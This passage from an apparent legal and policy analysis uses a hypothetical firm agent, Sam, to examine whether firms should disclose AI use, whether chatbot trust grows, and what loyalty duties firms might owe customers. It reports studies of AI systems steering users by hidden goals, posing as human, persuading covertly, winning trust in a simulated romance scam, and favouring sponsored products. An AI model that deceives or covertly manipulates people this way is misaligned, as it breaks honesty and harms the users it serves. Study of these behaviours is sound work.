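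Over months, the loss from telling customers stays roughly the same, while the chance that they find out for themselves grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer who does not know has a 3% chance each month of finding out that Sam is a machine, and that half of those who find out refuse to renew. Suppose also that telling everyone at the start would lose the firm 7% of its renewals, which is about the largest proportional loss that fits the truck-driver results. After five months, not telling would lose the firm slightly more renewals than telling.

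| If the renewal offer comes after | Customers who have found out | Renewals lost by silence | Renewals lost by telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 5 months | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| 8 months | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| 24 months | 52% | 26% | 7% |

On these figures, a firm makes more money by staying silent if the relationship lasts less than five months, and loses money by it if the relationship lasts longer. But if telling customers cut sales by 80%, as it did in the 2019 experiment, silence would be more profitable even if every customer found out. The firm's best policy therefore depends heavily on which experiment better describes its customers, and it could find out by running its own.

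The example probably understates the risk in one respect, because it treats each discovery as separate. One journalist who tests Sam and publishes the result can expose the firm to all its customers in a day, and if the firm has 10,000 customers, many people could notice something odd. A long relationship also gives each customer more chances to find out. Sam might answer a long message within a second at three in the morning, an employee might take over the thread and mention the AI's notes, or Maria might just ask.

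A firm also has reasons to stay silent. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's renewals may not care what customers discover next year. The firm may lose the sale if Maria finds out a week before she signs the three-year contract, whereas a week after signing she may be stuck with it. A firm that thinks this way has the strongest reason to keep quiet just before the offer, when she most needs to know.

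Competition adds to the pressure, because a candid firm can lose customers to a rival whose "Sam" passes for human. Schilke and Reimann warn that the trust penalty can encourage concealment and punish those who follow disclosure rules. Making disclosure compulsory would help, since a firm loses less by telling the truth if its rivals have to as well, but only if somebody checks that firms comply. Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that the threat of exposure can make people follow a disclosure rule if enforcement is strict.

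This reasoning about months goes beyond the data, because nearly every experiment described here covers a single contact: one sales call, one offer of a load, one chat, or one sitting with a few messages. The follow-up with the 572 drivers comes closest to an exception, but it tracked a change in how the bot spoke, not the growth of a relationship. Maria might feel more betrayed after eight months than a survey participant does after ten minutes, because she confided in Sam. Or eight months of prompt, useful answers might leave her not minding much, as customers with experience of AI minded less in 2019. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning customers to be told at the start, in the third month or just before the offer, and then recording who stayed, who signed and who later regretted it.

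For a firm like Maria's, mentioning automation once, early on, is an attractive compromise. The firm loses a few wary customers in month 1 but protects itself against the charge of hiding anything, and by month 8 many customers will have stopped thinking about the automation.

The firm has more incentive to hide Sam's purpose than to hide that Sam is a machine. In the British experiment, the AI label did the campaign no measurable harm, while the purpose disclosure halved the chatbot's effect and made people think worse of the campaign. The firm is also less likely to be found out. A customer can tell from Sam's texts that it is a machine, but can't discover the renewal score that way because it exists only in the firm's own systems. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a purpose disclosure is only as good as what the firm chooses to report, and they argue that such disclosures should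 be binding and open to audit.

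## Does a relationship of weeks or months give the firm more influence?

One argument for putting stricter duties on a firm's agent than on a shop assistant is that people come to trust someone they have dealt with for months, and the firm can exploit that trust. The longest studies support this argument only weakly. Trust in a chatbot rose slightly or not at all over a month, eight weeks of covert persuasion had far less effect than one open conversation, and a lender's AI callers had still collected less than its human callers after a year. But most of these studies used companions or research chatbots, and none followed customers who dealt with a firm's language-model agent for months before deciding whether to sign a contract.

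### Does trust grow?

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai to chat with an unfamiliar bot once a week for four weeks. The bot was deliberately plain, but it could draw on their earlier chats. After each chat, participants rated it on 22 measures, and the researchers compared these ratings with those participants had given their own companions. The table shows how far the bot's ratings fell below the companions' on six measures, mostly on 7-point scales.

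| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the bot | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement in the chat | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Belief that the bot can feel things | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Distress at the thought of losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Intimacy of what people disclosed | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

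Hwang and colleagues report that 16 of the 22 measures, including the first three in the table, converged towards people's ratings of their own companions, and they conclude that companionship can develop quickly. The figures also fit a more modest reading, in which the bot made a good first impression that weakened in the second week and then recovered. By week 4, people were about as attached to it as they had been after a single chat.

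Six measures did not converge. People became no more inclined to believe that the bot could feel things, and no more distressed at the thought of losing it. Their willingness to disclose things about themselves and their honesty when they did so showed no clear change, and how positive their disclosures were did not converge. The sixth, the intimacy of what they disclosed, also failed the researchers' test, but it rose more between the first week and the last than any other. So by week 4 people were telling the bot more personal things, even though they were hardly more attached to it. If the same is true of Sam, Maria could start confiding in it well before she trusts it deeply.

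These participants probably warmed to the bot more readily than Maria would to Sam. They already used companion apps, and the 26 who had dropped out by week 4 tended to be less engaged, which should have raised the later ratings. But they had only four chats, while Maria has about 70 exchanges with Sam. Trust that grows slowly could matter after eight months even if it was too slight to detect after one.

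In a much larger study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to use a general-purpose assistant, similar to ChatGPT, for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This assistant resembles Sam more than a companion does, because people used it to get things done.

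### The chatbot with hidden goals

Trust matters less if people can tell when a chatbot is steering them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults, most in their twenties, a chatbot called Day. Participants had nine chats on average over 26 days, about three and a half hours in all.

Before each chat, one language model read everything the person had written so far and produced a psychological profile, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to the person and goals for the session. A second model then held the conversation using those notes. In some periods its instructions were to explore one subject in depth and resist attempts to change it, and in others to get bored and switch topics. Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, but they didn't know about the goals or the strategies.

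The researchers revealed all this in a 40-minute interview. Participants first reread their own chats and picked out moments that struck them. They then read excerpts from other people's chats. Some recognised habits of Day's there that they had thought were personal responses to them. Finally, they saw their own profile, with the memories, the advice and the goals.

Before the final stage, 11 of the 22 had felt that Day sometimes had an agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. Yun and colleagues report that after that stage, all 22 saw their conversations differently. "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," one said. Another decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Half reinterpreted moments when Day had seemed to take a hint as part of a fixed strategy. One had believed Day learned that she didn't want to go deeper, but that version of Day never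 went deep with anybody.

Not everyone minded. One participant compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which you can use without knowing how it works. Another would rather not have known, because he would now keep looking for hooks. Sixteen still thought Day had adapted to them in some meaningful way. Twelve wanted more control, such as being able to tell it to stop digging when they were tired.

As in the study, someone dealing with Sam could feel pushed without knowing why. Maria might well notice that Sam asks a lot of questions, but she wouldn't learn about the renewal score from that. The study can't show whether Day's influence grew over the month, because it had no comparison group and measured perceptions through interviews. Day also had nothing to sell. Its goals were to learn about people, and the actions they took at its suggestion were harmless, such as visiting a bookshop.

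Day was also instructed to present itself as a human, and this often backfired. Five participants objected when it described doing physical things, such as making coffee or having lunch. They knew it was an AI, so the claims struck them as false.

### When people think they are talking to a human

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for seven days. One of the two was in fact an AI whose task was to win the participant's trust.

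Participants trusted the AI significantly more than the human (p = 0.007). A gap this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both equally. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. With so few participants, the exact rates could easily be different in another group, but it is worrying that trust and compliance were both higher for the AI.

Both partners had the same seven days, so the length of contact can't explain why the AI did better. The result is most relevant to an agent that customers mistake for a person, as the radio host did with "Daniel". It is less relevant to Sam, which told Maria in month 1 that it was an AI, unless she has forgotten this or stopped taking it into account.

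### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test of slow influence comes from the later part of Velez and colleagues' experiment. After the first four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to three groups for another eight weeks:

- In the covert group, the assistant argued against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It did so in passing, and at most once per conversation.
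- The control group used the same assistant without that instruction.
- The open-persuasion group also used the ordinary assistant. At the end, they had one conversation with a chatbot inside a survey that argued against their view directly.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. The conversation also shifted the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion shifted that share by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

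One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among the people it reached, covert persuasion had an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks are weak arguments, and the sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words in a covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

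If trust builds up and makes people easier to persuade, the effect should have grown over the weeks and been larger among people who trusted the assistant. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People who trusted the assistant beforehand moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

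The covert persuasion group was also slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the group trusted the assistant no less and used it about as much. A firm that dropped hints about renewal into every chat might therefore lose a little goodwill for almost no gain.

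The experiment did not test the comparison that matters most for Sam, which is whether a familiar assistant that argues openly persuades people more than an unfamiliar one. The chatbot that argued openly was not the assistant participants had used for twelve weeks, so it changed their opinions without any prior relationship. The closest evidence is a smaller test in the third week, when the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with their usual assistant. When the assistant was instructed to present social media favourably, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A familiar assistant can evidently persuade people when they discuss the subject with it, but this test had no unfamiliar assistant for comparison.

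For Maria, the findings are fairly reassuring about months 1 to 7, when Sam might occasionally hint at the value of a long contract. They are less reassuring about month 8, because Sam can send an offer whenever the firm likes and openly try to persuade her in the conversation that follows. The assistant in Velez and colleagues' study had to wait for somebody to mention jobs or money.

### Why a purchase may differ from an opinion

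Maria should be harder to persuade than a survey participant, who can change their mind about basic income without consequence, because a three-year contract commits her to monthly payments. But the firm has to persuade her only once. If her opinion fades after a week, which would count as a failure in a survey study, she is still bound by the contract she signed.

People also pay for reasons that have little to do with argument. They may be grateful, or reluctant to let somebody down, and these feelings could grow over a relationship even if their views on policy don't change. Velez and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this, because people don't feel obliged to change their opinion on basic income for an assistant's sake.

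Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Across their experiments, they attributed AI's advantage over human persuaders largely to how much information it could supply quickly. AI can do this on first contact, so that advantage doesn't depend on a relationship.

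The evidence that relationships affect payment comes from humans. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) found that late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank agent were more likely to clear their arrears, and less likely to fall behind again, than those who didn't. Agents with likeable voices got better results. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Karlan and colleagues (2015) that is closer to Sam's case because it used text messages. The texts improved repayment only when they included the name of the bank manager who had served the borrower before.

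A familiar name on a text can therefore be worth money to a lender. This effect is much less certain when the borrower knows the name belongs to a machine.

### A lender's own AI callers

Choi and colleagues studied a large Chinese online lender that used both humans and AI to phone people who were late with a payment. Of the long studies, this one is closest to Sam's situation in that the AI worked for a firm and the outcome measured was money. The researchers followed each debt for a year and measured how much of the overdue sum the lender recovered, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

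The first comparison used a company rule that kept borrowers who owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less with the AI permanently and moved larger debts to human callers within six days. Borrowers just below and just above the limit were otherwise much alike. After a month, the AI had recovered about 9 percentage points less of the overdue sum than the human callers had, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind.

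The second was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Half the borrowers heard only from humans, and the other half heard from the AI for four days before humans took over.

| Days since the payment was due | Shortfall in the group that the AI called first |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers recovered nearly all of the loss within a month, but they never recovered the rest. The borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by humans, 60% missed the next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those the AI had called first. The difference was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment. Four days of AI calls seem to have slightly weakened the lender's influence over these borrowers for a year, the opposite of what the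 argument about growing trust predicts.

Promises may be part of the explanation. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human. Those who did promise the AI were also less likely to keep their word than those who had promised a human. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything, or may find it less embarrassing to break a promise to one.

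Some of the human callers' advantage came from pressure rather than rapport, and no firm should want its agent to copy that pressure. Choi and colleagues found that humans phoned more often than the AI in the early weeks, and for part of the period they were much more likely to call the borrower's relatives and colleagues. The AI still did worse when neither side called anyone but the borrower.

The AI was also primitive by today's standards. In the calls, made from 2021 to 2023, it sorted replies into seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. Borrowers may have resented the poor quality of the calls more than the fact that the caller was artificial. The researchers found that weaker human calls, made at weekends or by inexperienced staff, did not do similar lasting damage. But those calls were still far more effective than the AI's,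 so the comparison doesn't rule out poor quality as the cause.

*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) reports that language-model voice agents are now entering contact centres, but that debt collection systems commonly still follow a set sequence because regulation fixes much of what a collector must say and in what order. Choi and colleagues' results may therefore remain a fair guide to AI debt collection for longer than to sales. Sam converses freely, has been pleasant to Maria for months and is offering her something, so she has less reason to resent it than a late borrower has to resent a scripted voice.

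If the finding about promises carries over, the firm has another reason to let Maria forget that Sam is a machine. She may feel that she owes much more to a person who has looked after her for eight months than to software.

### Persistence and timing

A long relationship can give the firm influence even if Maria never trusts Sam more than she did in the second month. One source is persistence. In the Chinese experiment, the AI caught up somewhat with human callers after the first month, and Choi and colleagues think this may be because it kept calling. A year after the due date, people who hadn't paid were still getting almost two calls a day from the AI, while human callers had largely eased off. Sam can ask about the contract again and again at almost no cost to the firm.

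Timing may matter more than the length of the relationship. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people for whom an opening to mention basic income had arisen within a day of the final survey. Among them, covert persuasion had an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the average. With a one-week window, the effect was 0.06. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result fits the idea that the effect of a passing remark wears off within days. If so, a firm would gain much more from one message just before a decision than from seven months of hints.

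Sam is well placed to send that message because it has a record of when Maria's current contract runs out and what she wrote in month 3. A stranger selling alarms by phone might be just as persuasive for ten minutes, but he wouldn't know that she lives alone or has lost her job. The firm's knowledge of Maria and its freedom to choose the moment are therefore a stronger argument for stricter duties than trust that grows month by month.

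## Could the firm owe its counterpart loyalty?

A lawyer advising a client must put her interests ahead of his own, but a home-security company that knows just as much about Maria does not have to. Most proposals to impose loyalty on AI agents would not change this, because they protect the person an agent acts for, and Maria is the person it writes to. A few could protect her, based on the information she has shared or the way the firm designed Sam. An older doctrine also lets courts find fiduciary duties where one person has won another's trust and gained power over her.

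### What loyalty demands

Some relationships are fiduciary by category, such as lawyer and client or trustee and beneficiary. Outside those categories, courts look at the facts. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, quotes a common description of a fiduciary as someone "in a position to take advantage of the other party". That can't be the whole test, because it often fits a car dealer too.

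Legal theorists have proposed narrower tests. Paul Miller defines a fiduciary as someone with discretionary power over another person's significant interests, such as a trustee who can sell the trust's shares without asking. Sam has no such power, since only Maria can sign her contract. James Edelman argues that the duty comes from an undertaking to act for someone else, so under his test it would depend on what Sam has led Maria to expect.

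The core duty is loyalty. According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a human agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An agent can breach this duty without harming the principal. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secret is disloyal even if the client loses nothing, and may have to hand over the profit.

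Suppose, for example, that in month 8 the three-year contract costs $40 a month, with a fee of 75% of the remaining payments for leaving early, and the firm also sells a month-to-month plan for $45. If Maria stays for three years, the contract saves her $180. If she runs out of money and cancels after six months, she will have paid $1,140 under the contract, compared with $270 under the monthly plan. If those are the only two outcomes, the contract saves her money on average only if the chance that she cancels is below about 17%.

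A loyal adviser who knew that Maria had lost her job would explain this before she signed. If the firm is dealing with her at arm's length, it may generally leave her to work it out from the terms.

### Duties that come from shared information

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2014 that the law treat online services as "information fiduciaries". *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that, because of a relationship, "has taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain". The model is the doctor or lawyer, to whom people must reveal sensitive facts to get help. Balkin wrote in his original post on his blog, Balkinization (2014), that such a company would have to consider whether its information practices created a conflict of interest, and might also have to disclose how it was using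 a customer's data.

That definition doesn't require Maria to have hired Sam. She is the firm's customer, and the firm learned about her job through their relationship. But the duty covers how the firm uses her information, so how much it protects her depends on how the firm chose the offer. If software picked the three-year contract because people who live alone and have just lost a job tend to accept it, the firm used what she confided against her. If every customer with an expiring contract gets the same offer, the firm has used nothing she confided, and the duty gives her no clear right to hear about the monthly plan.

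Courts have been slow to adopt the idea. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* (2019) noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and valued the concept mainly as a model for legislation. Scholz's *Fiduciary Boilerplate* (2020), however, argues that assurances such as "your privacy is important to us" are more than puffery and that the law is starting to recognise fiduciary relationships between consumers and firms. Precedent in Maria's state points the other way. In *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a company does not necessarily become a fiduciary when it is given a valuable secret to develop in return for royalties.

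Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) goes further than Balkin's definition because it covers design as well as data. Under its proposed duty, companies could not design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of "trusting parties". That phrase suits Maria better than "user" because her trust in the firm is what counts. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hartzog (2023) added that the more exposed people are to language models, the more loyalty lawmakers should demand from those who deploy them. The firm would then owe Maria more in month 8 than in month 1, because she has told Sam more. The duty is vague, an objection Richards and Hartzog acknowledge. For example, a firm could argue in good faith that a saving of $5 a month is in Maria's best interests.

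### Duties that come from delegation

The Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues proposes four obligations for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents:

- They should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
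- They should use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They should get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The second and third would bear directly on Sam's offer, which steers Maria towards the firm's own product and may draw on what she wrote in month 3. But Genasci Smith and colleagues call their proposal narrow. The duties apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within the limits of that delegation. They take this limit from the federal pensions law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Maria has delegated no authority to Sam, so Sam would not owe her these duties.

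She could change that with one text, such as "Just renew me on whatever's cheapest." If Sam agrees, Sam has a task from her and some discretion in carrying it out, because $40 is the lower monthly price but the contract may cost her more overall. On the Stanford test, the firm would arguably owe her loyalty for that one choice. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) points to the opposite answer. In its example, a customer tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book her a flight for under $300, and she remains at best a third party.

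Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, published in June, would write duties of this kind into federal law. An agent could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefited the agent to the user's detriment, caused reasonably foreseeable harm or defied the user's reasonable expectations. It could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling. No contract or consent could waive these duties. But the draft covers only software that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal on their behalf with an online platform that has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Sam meets neither condition, even if Maria asks it to find the cheapest plan.

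Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), although the Stanford brief still described it as a draft in August. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, described it as pending there. The introduced version keeps the non-waivable duties and assumes that consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, as the law firm's analysis confirms. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

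### Duties that come from acting like a friend

Erickson's argument comes closest to covering Sam. He distinguishes it from Balkin's by basing the duty on design. He argues that a company that builds a conversational agent to seem understanding, attentive or competent to advise takes on matching responsibilities. Sam has a first name, remembers what Maria writes and asks how she is coping. If the firm then lets Sam recommend a plan, it has built something that looks a good deal like an adviser.

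On this view, the firm could handle the conflict between Maria's interests and its renewal target by disclosing it, removing it, or having Sam decline to advise her. In Erickson's example, a chatbot that advises on small-business loans would have to disclose that its owner takes money from payday lenders. In Sam's case, the renewal score is the equivalent of that funding.

Erickson writes about users of general assistants, and extending his argument to a firm's counterpart raises a problem. The law does not make human salespeople fiduciaries for being warm and remembering a customer's children. If human warmth creates no duty of loyalty, it is unclear why imitated warmth should. The best answer is that people can usually see a human seller's role but may not know what an AI agent wants, or whether it wants anything. This difference supports a duty to make the agent's role clear more strongly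 than it supports a duty to put Maria first.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by its senior fellow Sally Hubbard, offers policymakers that choice. If they don't make AI agents serve the people who use them, they should at least make sure those people know when an agent serves a corporation. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough, because it helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to use it and an alternative to switch to. Disclosure is more likely to help Maria than most of the users they discuss, because she can buy an alarm from another company and makes the final decision herself. A user who has sent an agent out may never see the options it rejected.

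### When trust itself creates the duty

Courts can sometimes find a fiduciary duty without any new statute. Under the doctrine of confidential relationships, the duty can arise between friends, relatives or business contacts if one person trusts the other, and the other accepts that trust and gains real dominance or influence as a result. A California appeal court listed the usual elements in *Richelle L. v. Roman Catholic Archbishop* (2003): one party is vulnerable to the other, this gives the stronger party power, the stronger party has sought or accepted that power, and the weaker party can then no longer protect herself effectively. Many states also require the stronger party to prove that a transaction it profited from was fair.

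*Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a federal appeal applying Illinois law, is a useful comparison. The court held that Miller, an accountant, owed fiduciary duties to Burdett, whom he had steered into investments that turned out badly. Accountants are not automatically fiduciaries, but Miller had cultivated Burdett's trust over several years and presented himself as an expert on investments. He also knew that she followed his advice without question and did not seek a second opinion.

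Maria would probably lose on the facts in the story, though her case shares some features with Burdett's. The firm had Sam seek her confidence by asking how she was coping, and it knows far more about alarm contracts than she does. She is also out of work and lives alone. But Burdett had in effect let Miller make her investment decisions. Maria has only told Sam about her troubles, and nothing in the story shows that she lets it decide things for her. The evidence that trust grows over months of contact with a chatbot is also weak, so a court could not infer dominance from the eight months alone.

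Different messages could change the result. Suppose Sam had advised Maria on every upgrade since month 1, she had answered "whatever you think" each time, and in month 8 Sam had written, "Trust me, take the three-year plan." The memory record would then help her, because it would prove both that she relied on Sam and that the firm knew it, whereas claims like Burdett's usually depend on what two people remember of their conversations.

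Another obstacle in California is *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), in which the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim that a cereal maker was a fiduciary for the children who saw its advertisements. The court held that a fiduciary must either knowingly undertake to act on another's behalf and for that person's benefit, or enter a relationship on which the law imposes that undertaking. An agent's statement that "I'm on your side" could be evidence of such an undertaking, but its reminder about a battery could not.

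Maria might do better with an argument that doesn't require a fiduciary duty. In *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* (1968), a Florida dance studio sold Audrey Vokes, a widow of 51, 2,302 hours of lessons for $31,090.45 in less than sixteen months. Its staff kept praising her progress, but she alleged that she had no aptitude and could hardly hear the beat. The studio called the praise sales talk. An appeal court let her case proceed because an opinion can count as a statement of fact when the speaker has superior knowledge and the parties are not dealing at arm's length. On that reasoning, "This plan suits you best" could be a misrepresentation if the firm's data suggested otherwise, even though the firm owed Maria no loyalty.

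### Can a company be loyal to someone it sells to?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a second duty to users would divide their loyalties because what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. In their summary for the symposium, Khan and Pozen add that a doctor's patient understands and approves the core terms of the relationship, while over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests. They fear that the fiduciary label misrepresents these companies and diverts effort from reforms that would change their business models or market power.

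Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), replies that Khan and Pozen misread corporate law. Directors must run a company within the law, so if a statute required loyalty to customers, they would have to comply even at shareholders' expense. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock often act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Tuch argues that customers often need the duty because companies are self-interested. He concedes that strict duties could force major changes in how some firms make money.

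Tuch's argument about corporate law is stronger than Khan and Pozen's. Their point about incentives is also weaker for an alarm company than for Facebook, because Facebook's paying customers were advertisers, while the alarm company loses Maria's money if she leaves. Their worry about the label applies better here. If a statute declared the firm loyal to Maria and nobody enforced it, she might stop comparing prices and end up worse off than if she had treated Sam as a salesman.

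A harder objection is that the firm is the other party to the sale. BlackRock's clients pay it to invest for them, but Maria doesn't pay the alarm company to choose her alarm. If a rival offered the same monitoring for $30 a month, an adviser loyal to Maria would tell her. Sam's managers owe loyalty to the firm, and under the rules Kolt describes, they could breach that duty by helping her against the firm's interests. On price, Sam can't do its best for both, however careful it is, because every dollar Maria saves is a dollar the firm doesn't receive.

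The law lets some fiduciaries do business with the people they serve. Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.8, a lawyer may buy a client's house if the terms are fair and set out in writing, and the client has had a chance to consult another lawyer and agrees in writing. But the rule exists to protect a duty the lawyer already had to the client, so it is no reason for an ordinary seller to take on such a duty.

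A more promising reply is that the firm could owe loyalty in some of its functions and not others, as in pensions law. An employer must be loyal when it manages the pension fund but not when it sets wages. Likewise, the firm could owe Maria loyalty in how it uses what she confided, but still bargain over price in its own interest. This would answer the objection without leaving her unprotected in month 8.

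### Can software be loyal?

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that AI agents can't fulfil fiduciary duties. A human agent can suppress her own interests and serve one principal, but the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer and the user jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour. Its loyalty is therefore divided before anyone gives it a task. The threat of liability can't deter it either. They cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

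Erickson and the Stanford brief avoid part of this problem by placing the duty on companies. Responsibility is also easier to trace for Sam than for a general assistant, because one firm sets Sam's goal, writes its instructions and keeps its record, even if a vendor and a model developer are involved.

A firm might sincerely instruct Sam to be loyal and find that the model steers customers anyway. Employers face the same risk with staff and are usually liable for what employees do at work. The firm could also have ordinary software state the price of the monthly plan and the exit fee in every three-year offer, as it could with Sam's goal.

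### Who decides what is good for Maria?

Loyalty can turn into paternalism. Suppose Sam, out of loyalty, decides that Maria shouldn't sign a three-year contract while she has no wage, and so never mentions it. Maria may have savings, a job offer she hasn't told Sam about, or a frightening neighbour. She has lost a discount because software guessed about her life from a text she sent five months earlier. Applied to thousands of customers, the same reasoning could leave people who admit to money trouble with worse options than people who don't, and customers would learn to hide it.

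Erickson replies that a fiduciary should be an adviser and not a moral authority. It could refuse to take part in egregious acts but otherwise give people risky information with a warning. How far it intervenes should depend on how severe and likely the harm is, whether the harm is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. A possible loss of $870 on an alarm contract justifies a clear warning but not a refusal. Sam should therefore show Maria both plans, explain what happens if she has to leave early, and accept her choice.

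This reply works because it makes loyalty less demanding. If Sam only has to explain the options honestly and warn her about the exit fee, lighter duties might achieve most of the same result.

### Duties short of loyalty

Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes a middle course between the fiduciary and the technology provider that disclaims all risk: a contractor, whose contract specifies what it owes. Other fields of law have their own intermediate duties. Applied to Sam, they could produce these texts:

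| Duty | Sam's offer in month 8 |
|---|---|
| Arm's length | "You can have three more years at $40 a month. Shall I set that up?" |
| Good faith in negotiating | "It's $40 a month for three years. If you leave early, you pay 75% of what's left." |
| Suitability | "You told me you'd lost your job. Unless you're sure of your income, I'd suggest the monthly plan at $45." |
| Consent to dual agency | "I work for the company, and it scores me on renewals. I can help you compare our plans, but I can't put you first. Do you want my help on that basis?" |

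American contract law implies a duty of good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, but generally not in negotiating a new one. The firm could not obstruct Maria's right to leave her current contract to push her into the next. It could still offer her the three-year plan without mentioning the monthly one. French law requires more. Since 2016 the Civil Code has required good faith in negotiations, and a party who knows something decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other is legitimately unaware of it or trusts that party. The information must bear directly on the content of the contract or the status of the parties. The exit fee would qualify, but the renewal score probably would not.

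**Suitability.** An American stockbroker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, given facts such as her finances, time horizon and need for ready cash. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission has applied a stricter standard for retail customers, Regulation Best Interest, which forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's when they make a recommendation. Firms must also eliminate sales contests and quotas based on selling specific securities within a limited period. A similar rule for Sam would forbid it to recommend the three-year plan without considering the lost job, and might forbid a quarterly renewal target.

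These rules cover only recommendations, so they might not apply if Sam merely listed both plans with their prices. Such a list would still serve Maria fairly well, provided it included the exit fee. A suitability rule would also give the firm a reason to ask about her income and savings, so she would give up more of her privacy in exchange for the protection.

In many states, an estate agent may represent both the buyer and the seller of a house if both give informed consent, an arrangement called dual agency. Neither then gets the agent's undivided loyalty. Colorado and Florida forbid dual agency and instead let a broker assist both sides as a neutral intermediary. Cheong and colleagues give the general rule that an agent with several principals needs the consent of all of them.

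Dual agency fits Sam badly because Sam is the seller's own tool and is not independent, but its conditions for valid consent are still useful. The American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent who acts for both sides to deal with each in good faith and to disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. The renewal score would almost certainly be one of those facts, so dual agency is the most likely of these lesser duties to get it disclosed. If the firm refused to disclose the score, it could not get Maria's informed consent. Sam would then have to stop advising her and tell her only about the plans, their prices and the exit fee.

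## What does the agent owe people about its memory of them?

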